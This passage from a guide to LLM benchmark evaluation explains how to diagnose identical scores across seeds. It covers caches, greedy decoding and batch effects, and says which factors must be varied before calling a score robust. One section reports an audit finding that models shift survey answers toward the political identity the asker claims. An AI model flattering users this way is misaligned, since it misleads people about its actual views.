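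## How to diagnose identical scores

To find out why no verdict changed between runs, the evaluator has to compare the answers behind the scores, then do a few reruns that should produce a difference. The first three of the six steps need only the logs of the original runs. The other three can use a sample of about 50 questions, so the diagnosis takes much less computation than another full evaluation.

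The evaluator should first check that the totals are really equal, because tables often round to one decimal place. With 500 questions, each answer is worth 0.2 points. If one of five runs had one more correct answer than the others, the standard deviation would be 0.09 points, which rounds to 0.1, so 70.0 ± 0.0 means that all five totals are equal. On the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, the same difference gives a standard deviation of 0.03 points, which rounds to 0.0. For benchmarks with more than about 900 questions, the evaluator should therefore compare the numbers of correct answers.

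### Checks that need only the logs

The decoding settings are the first thing to check, because identical scores are unremarkable under greedy decoding but surprising under sampling. The temperature alone can be misleading. *WinDOM*, a study of models that locate elements on a screen, lists a temperature of 1.0 for its evaluations, but the developers had switched sampling off, so the temperature had no effect.

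Next, the evaluator compares the raw outputs. The easiest way is to compute a hash of each answer, a short fingerprint that is always the same for identical texts and practically never the same for different ones. The hash should cover everything the model wrote, including any visible reasoning, but not what the software adds, such as timestamps and response identifiers. One hash per question works better than one for the whole results file, since a harness that sends requests in parallel may save the same answers in a different order. Also hashing the prompts will reveal an inserted date or a changed few-shot example.

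Answer length is a poor substitute for the hash. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested compressed language models on Polish tasks that require tools. Ten pairs of tasks had identical prompts and differed only in how strictly the scorer judged the final answer. Running three models at six compression levels, with greedy decoding and the same seed, gave 180 pairs of answers. The two answers had the same number of steps and tokens in 109 pairs, but the same text in only 100.

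Hosted reasoning models often return only their final answer, so a matching hash doesn't show whether the hidden reasoning also matched. If the answer is a single letter, the match is weak evidence for any conclusion.

The third step is to compare the verdicts question by question. Two runs with equal totals may differ in which questions the model answered correctly. If so, the number of verdicts that changed from right to wrong equals the number that changed from wrong to right. In the sampling version of the invented example, the model had a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Two independent runs would disagree on about 50 of those questions, so if their totals were equal, about 25 verdicts would typically have changed in each direction.

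If the text is identical but a verdict differs, the variation comes from the scoring, most likely from a language model used as a judge.

If the text differs but every verdict stays the same, the model may be consistently right on some questions and consistently wrong on others, or the scorer may be unable to register the difference. A simple test of the scorer is to give it one answer that should pass and one that should fail. Prejzner did this for all 113 tasks in the study before running any model, but the checks missed a fault in ten of them. Those tasks gave the model some temperatures and asked for an average. The scorer rejected every answer that involved a tool, although the prompt contained no rule against using tools.

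The larger of the two main models used tools on all ten tasks at its highest precision and scored 0 out of 10. Four of its answers contained the right value and failed only because of the unstated rule. As long as the model kept using tools, more seeds would have produced more zeros. Prejzner found the fault in a later audit and added the rule to the prompt. The model then stopped using tools and scored 1 out of 10. The low score was therefore mostly real, but its stability was not evidence of that.

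### Reruns that should produce a difference

The evaluator now runs the benchmark twice with one seed and once with another, restarting the engine each time. If the two runs with the same seed match and the third differs, the seed is probably working. If all three match at a temperature above 0, the seed probably isn't reaching the sampler, or a cache is returning stored answers.

If all three differ, the engine may be ignoring the seed, or the seed may work but rounding differences change the answers. The position of the first difference helps show which. If the seed works, two answers from the same seed begin with the same draws and usually match until they reach a near-tie. If the engine ignores the seed, they diverge about as early as answers from different seeds do. For example, if the first difference is typically at token 180 for repeated seeds and at token 6 for different seeds, the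 seed works, even though no two complete answers match. If both figures are about 6, the seed isn't working.

Comparing the spread of scores within and across seeds is a much less efficient way to answer the same question, because a handful of scores gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The fifth step is a positive control, a test in which a working system has to show an effect. The evaluator raises the temperature to 1 or more, removes any `top_p` or `top_k` restriction, switches off the caches in the harness and the gateway, and tries several seeds. The test only checks whether the text changes, so it doesn't matter if the model's answers get worse.

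The control needs long answers because short ones can easily match by chance. If the candidate tokens at some position have probabilities p_j, two independent draws choose the same token with probability Σ_j p_j², which is about 0.98 when the top token has a probability of 99%. Two answers of 200 such tokens match with probability 0.98^200, or about 1.8%, so 50 pairs of answers will almost never all match by chance. But if the answers are single letters and the top letter has a probability of 99.9% on every question, two independent runs of 50 questions agree completely about 90% of the time.

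Open-ended prompts with many plausible answers work best as controls. The OpenVINO GenAI user's request for random numbers was one example. If a hosted model doesn't accept a temperature setting, the evaluator can send it such a prompt several times at the default.

If the text changes in the control, either the higher temperature or the missing cache could be responsible. The evaluator can distinguish the two with another run at the original temperature, with the caches still off. If the answers vary in that run, a cache had probably been hiding the variation. If they don't, the original settings left the sampler too little choice. If the text doesn't change in the control, the evaluator has to trace the seed and the stored answers through the pipeline.

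The last step is to change the batch size, for instance from one request at a time to 64 at once. This tests whether the answers stay the same under different numerical conditions, rather than under different seeds. Under greedy decoding with ordinary kernels, some long answers should change. If none do, the possible reasons are the same as for matching answers on a busy server, such as a batch-invariant mode or an active cache.

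On a hosted service, evaluators can compare busy and quiet times instead. Shuffling the questions and sending a few twice in the same run also helps on any system, and Prejzner's results below show why.

### What each pattern shows

| Pattern | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text at temperature 0 | The outputs repeated, as greedy decoding would lead one to expect | Whether they would repeat with another batch size, question order or GPU; whether a cache returned them |
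| Identical text above temperature 0 | The runs made the same draws, reused stored answers, or had almost no choice of token | Which of the three it was; the positive control can usually tell |
| Different text, equal verdicts | Something changed the answers, but no question changed its mark | Whether the model is consistent or the scorer can't register the change; whether the seed or rounding changed the text |
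| Different verdicts, equal totals | The changes cancelled out | How much the score usually varies |
| Equal spread within and across seeds | The seed adds no detectable variation | Whether the engine ignores the seed or other variation hides its effect |

The last pattern is easy to miss because seeing it requires repeating a seed. Cooper and colleagues' greedy runs would probably have produced it, since their three "seeds" differed only in batch composition.

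Suppose the log for the invented result of 70.0 ± 0.0 shows a temperature of 0.8. The hashes match for all 500 questions in all five runs, which rules out changes in individual answers that cancel out in the total. New runs with seeds 1, 1 and 2 also match. In the positive control, at temperature 1.2 with the caches off, 50 long answers are still the same for every seed. The evaluator then finds that the harness never put the seed into the request, and fixes this. Five new runs give 349, 356, 344, 352 and 347 correct answers, or 69.9 ± 0.9. The average is almost unchanged, but the spread now reflects variation between seeds.

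### How often independent runs tie

Before starting on any of this, a reviewer may want to know whether five equal totals could simply be luck. Suppose the runs are independent and question i has the probability p_i of a correct verdict. The number of correct answers in one run then has the variance

s² = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i).

All R runs tie if they all get some total k, so the chance of a tie is the sum of P(k)^R over all possible totals. When many questions are uncertain, P(k) follows a normal curve with standard deviation s, and an integral can replace the sum:

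P(tie) ≈ ∫ [exp(−(x − μ)² / 2s²) / √(2πs²)]^R dx,

where μ is the expected total. Raising a normal curve to the power R gives a narrower bell shape with the height (2πs²)^(−R/2) and the variance s²/R. The area under it is the height times √(2πs²/R), so

P(tie) ≈ (2πs²)^(−(R−1)/2) / √R.

In the invented example, 100 questions each have a 50% chance of being answered correctly, so s² = 25. The next table compares this with cases where fewer questions are uncertain. Its first two rows use the exact sum because the normal curve fits poorly with so few uncertain questions.

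| Questions with a 50% chance | s² | Two runs tie | Three runs tie | Five runs tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 37.5% | 16% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 18% | 3.6% | 0.17% |
| 100 | 25 | 5.6% | 0.37% | 0.0018% |

With 100 uncertain questions, five independent runs would all get the same total about once in 55,000 attempts, so a shared random state or a cache is a much more likely explanation than luck. Two equal totals are far less suspicious, because a results table with 20 rows, each based on two such runs, has about a 69% chance of containing at least one tie. With three runs per row, the chance is about 7%.

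The first row of the table is the important exception. There, the model's result is fixed on 498 of the 500 questions, and it has an even chance of getting each of the other two right, so its total can take only three values. Five runs all miss both questions with probability (1/4)^5, all get both right with the same probability, and all get exactly one right with probability (1/2)^5, so the chance of a five-way tie is 3.3%. A model's scores can therefore tie by chance reasonably often even when it samples at every token with a different seed in each run, because sampling affects the correctness of hardly any of its answers.

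Comparing verdicts is a sharper test than comparing totals. The chance that every verdict agrees in all R runs is

Π_i [p_i^R + (1 − p_i)^R].

With two open questions and five runs, the chance that all the runs agree on both questions is (1/16)², or 0.4%. Most runs whose scores tie by chance would therefore still have different verdicts on at least one question. With 100 open questions, even two runs would practically never agree on all of them.

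The p_i in these formulas can't be reliably estimated from runs that may be copies. If five runs are copies, every question has either five correct verdicts or none, so each estimated p_i is 0 or 1 and the calculated s² is zero. A tie then looks certain, but only because the estimates came from identical runs.

A better source is a pair of runs that already passed the seed test at the original temperature. If their verdicts differ on D questions, D/2 estimates s². Without such a pair, the evaluator can use the spread of published runs of a similar model on the same benchmark. A standard deviation of σ points on N questions corresponds to s = σN/100. The spreads that Hochlehnert and colleagues found on MATH-500 for the four models in the previous section range from 0.2 to 1.4 points, so s ranges from 1 to 7. The chance of a five-run tie is then between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 200,000. These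 odds are rough because each spread comes from only three runs, but they show how much the chance of a tie depends on the model.

### Three equal evaluations in WinDOM

*WinDOM* evaluated one trained model three times, on different GPUs of the same type. All three runs gave 278 correct answers out of 510 on one benchmark and 852 out of 1,530 on another. On the smaller benchmark, the results also matched within every task category.

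They correctly took the identical scores as evidence that the evaluation was deterministic, and didn't present them as evidence of robustness. To find out how much the training seed affected the scores, they trained the model with three different seeds. The scores varied by 0.4 to 0.9 points, depending on the benchmark.

The tie formula supports them. If rounding had given each total a standard deviation of only one question, three runs would have tied on both benchmarks less than 1% of the time. The question order could also differ between reruns, so the match probably didn't depend on repeating the same order.

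Their description of the evaluation as "bit-deterministic" is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. The model answers with the coordinates of a click, and the scorer accepts any click inside the target's rectangle. A rounding difference could move a click slightly without changing its score, so equal counts don't prove that the output text was identical. Comparing hashes of the outputs would have shown whether it was. The three runs also don't show what would happen on another type of GPU.

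### Matching reruns and diverging duplicates

After the unstated rule about tools was discovered, Prejzner reran the original ten tasks as a control, with two models, two compression levels and two settings of an option that repairs malformed answers. The text of all 80 outputs matched the originals exactly, even though the GPU's driver and software had changed in the meantime. Comparing only the verdicts would have shown very little, because both models had failed all ten tasks the first time.

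The pairs of identical prompts in the main test suite suggest that the pipeline is not fully deterministic, although it looks that way. In 80 of the 180 pairs, the two answers differed, even though they came from the same run with greedy decoding. More than half of those 80 pairs already differed in the first step.

Prejzner considers rounding in the GPU's arithmetic a likely cause, and suggests that the result may depend on where in a run the model receives a prompt. Such an effect would repeat exactly whenever the tasks run in the same order, so reruns would match while duplicates diverged. One possible mechanism is the reuse of stored computation from the preceding prompt, but the study doesn't test it. The main test suite also has no rerun, so it's unclear whether its diverging pairs would diverge in the same way again.

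The divergence affected the pass rates. One task in each pair required the right sequence of tool calls, and the other also required the right number in the answer. The stricter task can't be easier, but one model at 4-bit precision passed 50% of the looser tasks and 60% of the stricter ones. Prejzner traced the whole difference to pairs in which the two texts had diverged. In a study without duplicate prompts, nobody would have had reason to doubt either figure, and a rerun in the same order might well have reproduced it.

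Prejzner also ran the larger model with sampling, which works as a positive control for the seed.

| Precision | Greedy | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 54 | 8 | 49 | 48 |
| 3-bit | 48 | 13 | 43 | 51 |

The figures are tasks passed out of 67, and the runs with all three seeds used a temperature of 0.7. The seed evidently reached the sampler, and the benchmark was sensitive enough to show the difference. But independent draws can't explain the results for seed 1, because the number of passes in 67 independent tasks has a standard deviation of at most 4.1, and seed 1 passed about 40 fewer tasks than each of the other two at 8-bit precision.

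The harness reset the model's seed at every step of every task, so each step began with the same random draws. An unlucky draw near the start could have damaged the output format repeatedly. This would fit the failures, many of which involved malformed tool calls. Prejzner notes that the harness reset all three seeds this way, so the resets alone don't explain why performance collapsed with only one of them. A sampling run with a separate seed for each step and task would test the idea. Until then, the average over the three seeds is weak evidence about the model.

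### A seed that chose the validation examples

Kumar (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, used language models to assign topics, emotions or legal articles to documents. For each possible label, Kumar asked the model whether the document expressed it and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at a single position, without sampling any text. The software then converted the probabilities into decisions, using a threshold it set on 200 labelled validation examples.

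Kumar repeated the main experiments with seeds 13, 17 and 23. The scores below are micro-F1, which balances missed labels against wrongly assigned ones.

| Dataset | Micro-F1 over three seeds |
|---|---|
| GoEmotions (online comments) | 26.61 ± 0.00 |
| ECtHR (human rights cases) | 48.77 ± 0.00 |
| Reuters (news), default question | 62.76 ± 1.86 |
| Reuters (news), question about the main topic | 78.08 ± 2.65 |

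The first two rows alone don't show that the model's answers were extremely stable or that the seed had no effect. According to the appendix, the seed only selects the 200 validation examples, and the model's own computation is deterministic. The variation on Reuters shows that the seed did affect which examples were selected, at least for that dataset.

Kumar concludes that on GoEmotions and ECtHR, all three sets of validation examples led to the same decision rule. This is plausible because the software chooses from a coarse grid of nine thresholds and six calibration temperatures, so different examples can easily lead to the same choice. But Kumar infers the shared rule from the zero spread in scores. A log of the selected examples and thresholds would confirm it directly and rule out the possibility that those two datasets used the same validation examples every time.

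If Kumar is right, the zeros are real evidence that the scores are robust to the choice of validation examples. The scores can still depend on the wording of the question. On ECtHR, asking about a "violation" of each article instead of using the default wording lowered the score from 48.8 to 40.6.

### Repeated answers at temperature 1

In the political-bias audit by Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, most answers stayed the same even though sampling was on. Six models answered 500 multiple-choice survey questions under three conditions. In one, the prompt gave no information about the person asking. In the others, the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican. They collected four answers at temperature 1.0 for each of the 9,000 combinations of question, model and condition.

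In most combinations, all four answers were the same letter. The audit scores an answer by its distance from those of Democratic and Republican survey respondents, and the median standard deviation of this distance over the four draws was 0.000. The mean was 0.021, so some answers changed, which makes it unlikely that sampling had no effect at all. The models probably had a strong preference for one letter on most questions, although the audit doesn't report response identifiers that would rule out stored answers in individual cases.

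A model can give the same answer four times and still be fairly random. If it gives its most likely letter with probability p, four independent draws all give that letter with probability p⁴, which is one half at p ≈ 0.84. So a model that gives a different letter in about one draw out of six would still produce four identical answers about half the time. The median of zero shows that the typical answer is fairly stable, but not whether p is 90% or 99.9%.

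Törnberg and Schimmel use the repetitions more narrowly, to check whether random decoding could have produced their main result. They had found that the models moved much further to the right for a conservative than to the left for a progressive. Averaging over four draws instead of one changed each model's estimate of this difference by at most 0.023 on their scale and never reversed its direction. Even in the noisiest condition, the average standard deviation was about a fifth of the shift they were measuring. This is good evidence that the result doesn't come from random decoding.

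They also ran every combination once at temperature 0 and found the same pattern in all six models. This check is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the requests went through a gateway that may have dropped the temperature setting. The four draws at temperature 1.0 support the conclusion without this check.

The answers were much less stable when the prompt changed. When the prompt included no information about the person asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%.

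## What must be varied before a score can be called robust

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes "sampling stability", which is agreement between runs of the same prompt, from "perturbation stability", which is agreement between versions of a prompt that differ only in seemingly irrelevant details. Changing the decoding seed tests only sampling stability. A score can therefore repeat exactly even if small changes to the evaluation would have produced different scores.

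Testing whether a score is robust to some factor requires varying that factor. The table lists six claims someone might make about the hypothetical 70% score.

| Claim | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Another run would score about the same | Decoding seed | Everything else |
| The score doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt | Instructions, answer labels and layout | Questions, option order, scoring |
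| The model isn't relying on an option's position | Order of the options | Wording and labels |
| The model would do as well on similar questions | The questions | The method of writing them |
| Other people would get this score with their own software | Inference engine | Weights, exact prompt tokens, decoding settings |
| The score would hold on cheaper hardware | Number format, or compression of the weights | Engine and prompts |

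### Wording, option order and scoring

Of Parupudi's 26 configurations, 24 combine four prompt formats with six option orders and have the model write the letter or number of its answer. The other two use likelihood scoring. Parupudi also measured each factor separately, by counting the questions a model got right under every setting of that factor while the other factors stayed at a reference setting. These are the averages for the 12 models.

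| Factor varied | Settings | Questions right under every setting |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 1 | 75.2% |
| Option order | 6 | 59.8% |
| Prompt format | 4 | 39.6% |
| Scoring method | 3 | 31.4% |
| All three | 26 | 10.8% |

The total score can hide most of the effect of option order. With plain lettered options, gemma4-31b scored between 87.3% and 88.6% in each of the six option orders, but it got only 80.3% of the questions right in all six. About one in eleven of its correct answers at the reference setting therefore depended on the order.

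*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports results for versions of a model called Jev on 731 questions, each with ten options presented in eight different ways. Each version's accuracy varied by only 2.05 points across the presentations. Yet of the questions Jev first answered correctly, it got 28.0% to 29.5% wrong in at least one other presentation. On the hardest questions, the share was at least half.

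Format can also change which model ranks first. In Parupudi's comparison, gemma4-31b came first in all 12 configurations with the two plainer letter formats, and qwen3-14b came first in all six with numbered options. Someone who tested only one labelling style would have found one model ahead by at least 91 questions, and every greedy rerun would probably have reproduced that result.

The size of these effects calls for some caution because the harness could misgrade answers. The models could write at most eight tokens, and the harness marked an answer wrong if it found no answer letter or number in it. A model that started with an introductory phrase could therefore fail a question it could answer. The parser also converted the output to capitals before looking for a standalone A, B, C or D, so the English article "a" would have counted as answer A.

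Likelihood scoring also pushed some capable models close to the 25% that guessing would give. Parupudi accepts that a reader who considers this method unsuitable for chat models would drop those two configurations and see a smaller effect. The share of questions answered correctly under every setting can also fall but never rise as one adds settings. The 10.8% shows how little of a typical score was independent of the configuration, but for these reasons it isn't an estimate of what the models know.

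Answer extraction can matter as much as the prompt. Verma scored one saved set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K answers with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each answer gave 90.4%, requiring a number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%, and a looser rule gave 54.6%.

In another experiment, Verma changed only the maximum answer length. The score was 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens, 51.6% with 256 and 93.2% with 1,024, because the shorter limits cut answers off before the model reached a result. All of these runs used greedy decoding, so even the 0.08% score would probably have had a standard deviation close to zero over five seeds.

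### Engine and precision

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, tested whether a score stays the same when the inference engine changes. They ran five open models on four benchmarks with five engines, and used Hugging Face's Transformers library as a reference. Every run used greedy decoding, the same 16-bit weights, the same type of GPU and one request at a time. They repeated each combination with 12 seeds. The next table shows the GSM8K results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

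| Engine | Accuracy over 12 seeds |
|---|---|
| Transformers (reference) | 78.47 ± 0.00 |
| vLLM | 78.32 ± 0.00 |
| SGLang | 78.24 ± 0.00 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 ± 0.00 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 ± 0.00 |
| Ollama | 61.87 ± 0.00 |

An evaluator who used only Ollama would have reported 61.87 ± 0.00 after 12 seeds, 16.6 points below the reference. Verma cites this gap as a spread across five engines, but it includes the reference. The spread among the five engines alone is 16.45 points.

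Most of the score gap comes from settings that the engines applied by default. Ollama added an extra token at the start of each prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also penalized repeated words, and turning that off raised the score by 11.67 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they probably overlap. LMDeploy also added a starting token, and without it LMDeploy's score exactly matched those of SGLang and llama.cpp.

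These are hidden configuration changes, which an evaluator can find by comparing the prompt tokens and decoding settings that each engine actually used. Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues aligned these tokens and settings. On GPQA, a set of 198 science questions, turning off prefix caching in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's score by 3.54 points, or seven questions. Changing how LMDeploy chooses between exactly tied tokens lowered the model's score by the same amount.

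The effect of the engine also depends heavily on the model and benchmark. For Qwen3 30B on GSM8K, the highest and lowest scores were only 0.09 points apart. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the models kept the same order as with the reference, and the one reversal involved two models that were already close. Switching engines is therefore most likely to affect claims about small differences. The gaps between engines persisted at temperature 0.7, so greedy decoding isn't their only cause.

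Verma found that even within a single engine, changing only the attention backend (the software that computes attention) altered the output text for 39% to 55% of prompts. This is good evidence that exact text isn't reproducible across backends, but much weaker evidence that scores aren't, since most changes in wording don't change the final answer.

"Precision" can refer to the arithmetic or to the weights, and the two need separate tests. Running the same weights with more exact arithmetic tests for rounding effects, which Yuan and colleagues largely removed by switching to FP32. Compressing the weights to 8 or 3 bits, as Prejzner did, produces a different model, so a claim about the compressed version needs its own evaluation.

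### New questions and variants of old ones

Changing the seed can also produce new questions. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built a benchmark of conversations in which new facts may support or overturn an earlier conclusion. Their software generates the conversations from logical structures and invented words. To test whether the scores were reproducible, they used different seeds to generate 20 sets of questions, each with 30 conversations for each of two types of reasoning, and ran eight models on them.

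A model's accuracy on one type of reasoning had a standard deviation of 2.4 to 5.4 points across the 20 sets. This spread includes item-sampling error because the questions changed between sets. The main benchmark has 150 conversations per category, five times as many as each set, so its item-sampling error should be less than half as large.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that scores are highly reproducible, mainly from an intraclass correlation of 0.949. This statistic is approximately

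ICC ≈ σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b is the standard deviation among the average scores of the different models and reasoning types, and σ_w is the typical standard deviation across question sets. Their published averages give a σ_b of about 14.2 points and a σ_w of about 3.3, which reproduces the 0.949. If σ_b had been only 3.3 points, the same variation across question sets would have given 0.5. The high value shows that 30 conversations are enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not that they can rank two similar models.

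One of the study's main results also depended on the order in which a model gave two answers. More sets of test problems in the original order could not have revealed this, however many seeds were used. Sadhu and colleagues measured confirmation bias as a model's accuracy on facts that support its current belief, minus its accuracy on facts that contradict it. On one type of reasoning, a Gemma 4 model had a gap of −0.7 points, or practically no bias. After each new fact, the model had to state whether the conclusion still held and then how the fact affected it. When the researchers reversed the order of these two answers, the gap rose to 25.9 points.

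Another way to vary the questions is to check whether a model gets a whole group of related questions right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success across repeated tries and related prompts.

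Much of this drop follows from arithmetic. The measure is called "family pass^4", which normally means that all four attempts must succeed. A model with a 97% chance of success on each independent attempt would pass all four 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop matters to anyone who needs a system to be right every time, but by itself it isn't evidence that changing the wording makes the models less accurate.

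Even when a test is simply repeated, a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on another. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark on land changes in satellite images, asked each model 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 88.8% of the time on average, and right all three times on 85.4% of the questions. GPT-6 Luna averaged 40.4% but was right all three times on 18.6%.

Consistency across variants should therefore be compared with consistency across the same number of plain repeats. In the sampling version of the invented example, the model would get about 306 questions (61%) right in all four plain repeats. These are the 300 it always gets right and about 6 of the 100 uncertain ones. If it also gets about 61% right in all four rewritten versions, rewriting had no detectable effect. If it gets only 50%, rewriting accounts for about 11 points of the loss.

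### Greedy or sampled evaluation

Researchers disagree about whether to score one greedy answer per question or several sampled ones. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song et al., 2024) criticised evaluations for recording a single output and ignoring how much outputs vary. It also found that greedy decoding generally scored better than sampling, so a greedy score isn't necessarily an underestimate.

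The main argument for deterministic outputs is that other people can replay them exactly. If a score falls after a software update, an engineer can find the first token that changed. An auditor can check that a published answer came from the stated model. Thinking Machines Lab developed its batch-invariant kernels to make this replay possible.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and that one deterministic output hides nearly all of it. The paper distinguishes bitwise determinism (identical output) from distributional reproducibility (the same frequencies of different outcomes) and semantic stability (the same meaning or task result). It accepts that bitwise determinism is very useful for debugging, regression tests and some audits, but argues that evaluators should usually aim for the other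 two.

The argument for repeated sampling is strongest for rare failures. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt in 2% of samples. Greedy decoding will probably return a safe answer however often the evaluator repeats it, while 100 independent samples have an 87% chance of including at least one dangerous answer.

Joshi and colleagues also report that models which look reliable on a standard prompt often fail when the prompt is paraphrased or reordered. These failures are less clearly tied to decoding, since Parupudi found similar ones with greedy decoding throughout. They are mainly a reason to vary the prompt.

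The two sides are also less opposed than they seem, because sampled answers can be reproduced. On an engine whose computation repeats exactly, an evaluator can draw 20 answers with 20 recorded seeds and reproduce every one. The two sides disagree about whether one answer per question is enough.

*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained two small mathematics models on different selections of problems, with four training seeds per selection. It evaluated the resulting models with four sampled answers per problem, and again with one greedy answer.

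For the trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average score over six benchmarks differed by at most 1.7 points between the two methods. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model, were very different. In the next table, SHIFT, SHIFT-ES and LIFT are methods for choosing the training problems, and the standard deviations are across training seeds.

| Training problems | Sampled | Greedy |
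|---|---|---|
| All 1,389 | 56.6 ± 0.8 | 46.1 ± 2.7 |
| 56 chosen by SHIFT | 57.1 ± 0.7 | 45.1 ± 3.7 |
| 56 chosen by SHIFT-ES | 57.0 ± 0.7 | 39.3 ± 9.6 |
| 56 chosen by LIFT | 57.3 ± 0.5 | 41.0 ± 2.7 |

Greedy decoding lowered every score and made scores differ much more between training runs. Training on all the problems came last with sampling and first with greedy decoding, although the greedy scores vary too much between runs to support any ranking.

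Jiang and colleagues attribute this to greedy decoding sending the reasoning model into repetitive loops that never reached an answer. This is plausible, since 22.5% of the model's greedy answers to the problems in their two data sets ended in a word-for-word loop before training. But loops alone don't explain why only one model scored worse with greedy decoding, because the untrained Qwen model looped almost as often (21.3%) and scored slightly better with it.

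The comparison also changed the DeepSeek model's length limit, from 32,768 tokens when sampling to 12,288 with greedy decoding, so the shorter limit may have cut off some answers that would have been correct. Qwen's limit was the same in both. Using one sample instead of four matters less, because it can at most double the decoding noise, which is far too little to raise a standard deviation from 0.7 to 9.6. A greedy run with the longer limit would show how much of the drop comes from greedy decoding.

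On this evidence, Joshi and colleagues are right that a single greedy output can badly misrepresent a model, though not every model. An evaluator should score a model with the decoding settings its users will have, and can add one greedy run as a quick check. If the two scores differ a lot, the evaluator should look for repetitive loops and truncated answers before interpreting either score.

### A test plan for the 500-question benchmark

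Suppose the invented benchmark has four-option multiple-choice questions, and the evaluator has already corrected the seed handling. Five runs at temperature 0.8 gave 69.9 ± 0.9. The following plan changes one factor at a time and uses new seeds for every run.

| Factor | Runs to make | If the score holds | If the score changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding seed | The 5 existing runs | Another run should land within about 3 points | Average more runs |
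| Decoding rule | 1 greedy run | The score doesn't depend much on sampling | Check for loops, then report the rule that users will have |
| Wording and labels | 4 new prompts, 2 runs each | The score isn't specific to the original prompt | Report the range over all five prompts |
| Option order | 3 new orders, 2 runs each | Position has little effect on the average | Average over all four orders |
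| Question variants | 3 new versions of each question, 2 runs each | The score carries over to rewritten questions | Check whether the new versions are harder or the model has memorised the originals |
| Engine | 2 other engines, 2 runs each | The score carries over to these engines | Compare prompt tokens and defaults, then report each engine separately |
| Precision | 1 other number format, 2 runs | The score applies to both formats | Treat them as separate systems |
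| Answer extraction | None: apply 2 other rules to the saved text | The score doesn't depend on the parser | Read the answers on which the rules disagree |

The three new option orders should be rotations, so that each correct answer appears once in every position. The plan needs 27 new runs, which will produce 13,500 answers in total. Testing every combination of prompt, order, question version, engine and precision would mean running 480 configurations.

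Changing one factor at a time can miss settings that cause trouble only in combination, as Parupudi's figure of 10.8% suggests. Ten more runs, each with a randomly chosen combination of settings, are a reasonable check. If decoding gives scores a standard deviation of one point, ten runs will typically span about three points even if the settings make no difference, so only a clearly wider range indicates a problem.

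The evaluator should also decide in advance how large a change would matter, say three points. If single runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between an average of two runs and an average of five has a standard error of √(1/2 + 1/5), or 0.84 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 1.6. A new average within 1.4 points of the original is then within the limit, and one more than 4.6 points away is clearly outside it. If the difference falls between those values, the evaluator needs more runs. For question variants, the evaluator should calculate the margin from the differences on individual questions, because the new versions aren't the same test.

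These rules apply to the average score. The saved verdicts also show whether the model gets the same questions right under each setting. The baseline for the four option orders is the 61.3% expected from four plain repeats.

Suppose the two other engines give 69.4% and 70.6%, but one of the new prompts gives 64.0%. The evaluator can then call the score robust, to within three points, to a change between these three engines, but not to a change in wording. The evaluator should report 64.0% as the low end of the range over the five prompts.

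## What to report and which standards ask for it

A table entry of 70.0 ± 0.0 "over five seeds" satisfies most current reporting rules for benchmark results, because it gives an average, a spread and a number of runs. The rules rarely require evaluators to say whether the seed could have affected the result, so an author can follow them and still leave readers unable to tell whether the five runs were independent or one deterministic run repeated.

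### Conference checklists

In its 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist*, the computational linguistics conference NAACL asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and for summary statistics such as the mean, variance or error bars. The invented result includes both. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is largely based on the 2021 checklist of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

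NeurIPS has since expanded its question about error bars. Recht (2025) quotes the successive versions in *standard error of what now*. The 2023 version gives error bars "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times" as an example. In 2024, NeurIPS added that authors should state which factors of variability their error bars capture.

This addition helps with inert seeds, because an author who has to write "decoding seed" may notice that the decoder was greedy. But an author who doesn't notice can still give an answer that looks complete. The rule would work better if authors also had to show that the factor varied.

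Recht calls the growing list of rules "statistics creep", but accepts that it is good to check whether a randomized algorithm gives stable results. The invented example partly supports this complaint, because the ± 0.0 is an extra statistic that readers can't interpret until they know what produced it.

According to *paper information checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS instructions, authors can also answer "no" to reporting error bars if they give a reason, such as the amount of computation required. This is a fair reason for long agent tasks, and reporting a single run is more informative than presenting five copies of it as five runs.

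Evaluators can usually repeat some of the tasks when repeating all of them costs too much. Suppose each of 500 agent tasks costs $10. One full run then costs $5,000 and five cost $25,000, but running 50 randomly chosen tasks four more times adds only $2,000. If a fifth of the tasks could either pass or fail on a given run, as in the sampling version of the invented example, these repeats would typically estimate the decoding standard deviation to within about 15%.

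Lack of space is a weaker excuse. NeurIPS (2026) limits papers to nine pages but doesn't count the checklist or technical appendices.

### Recommendations from researchers

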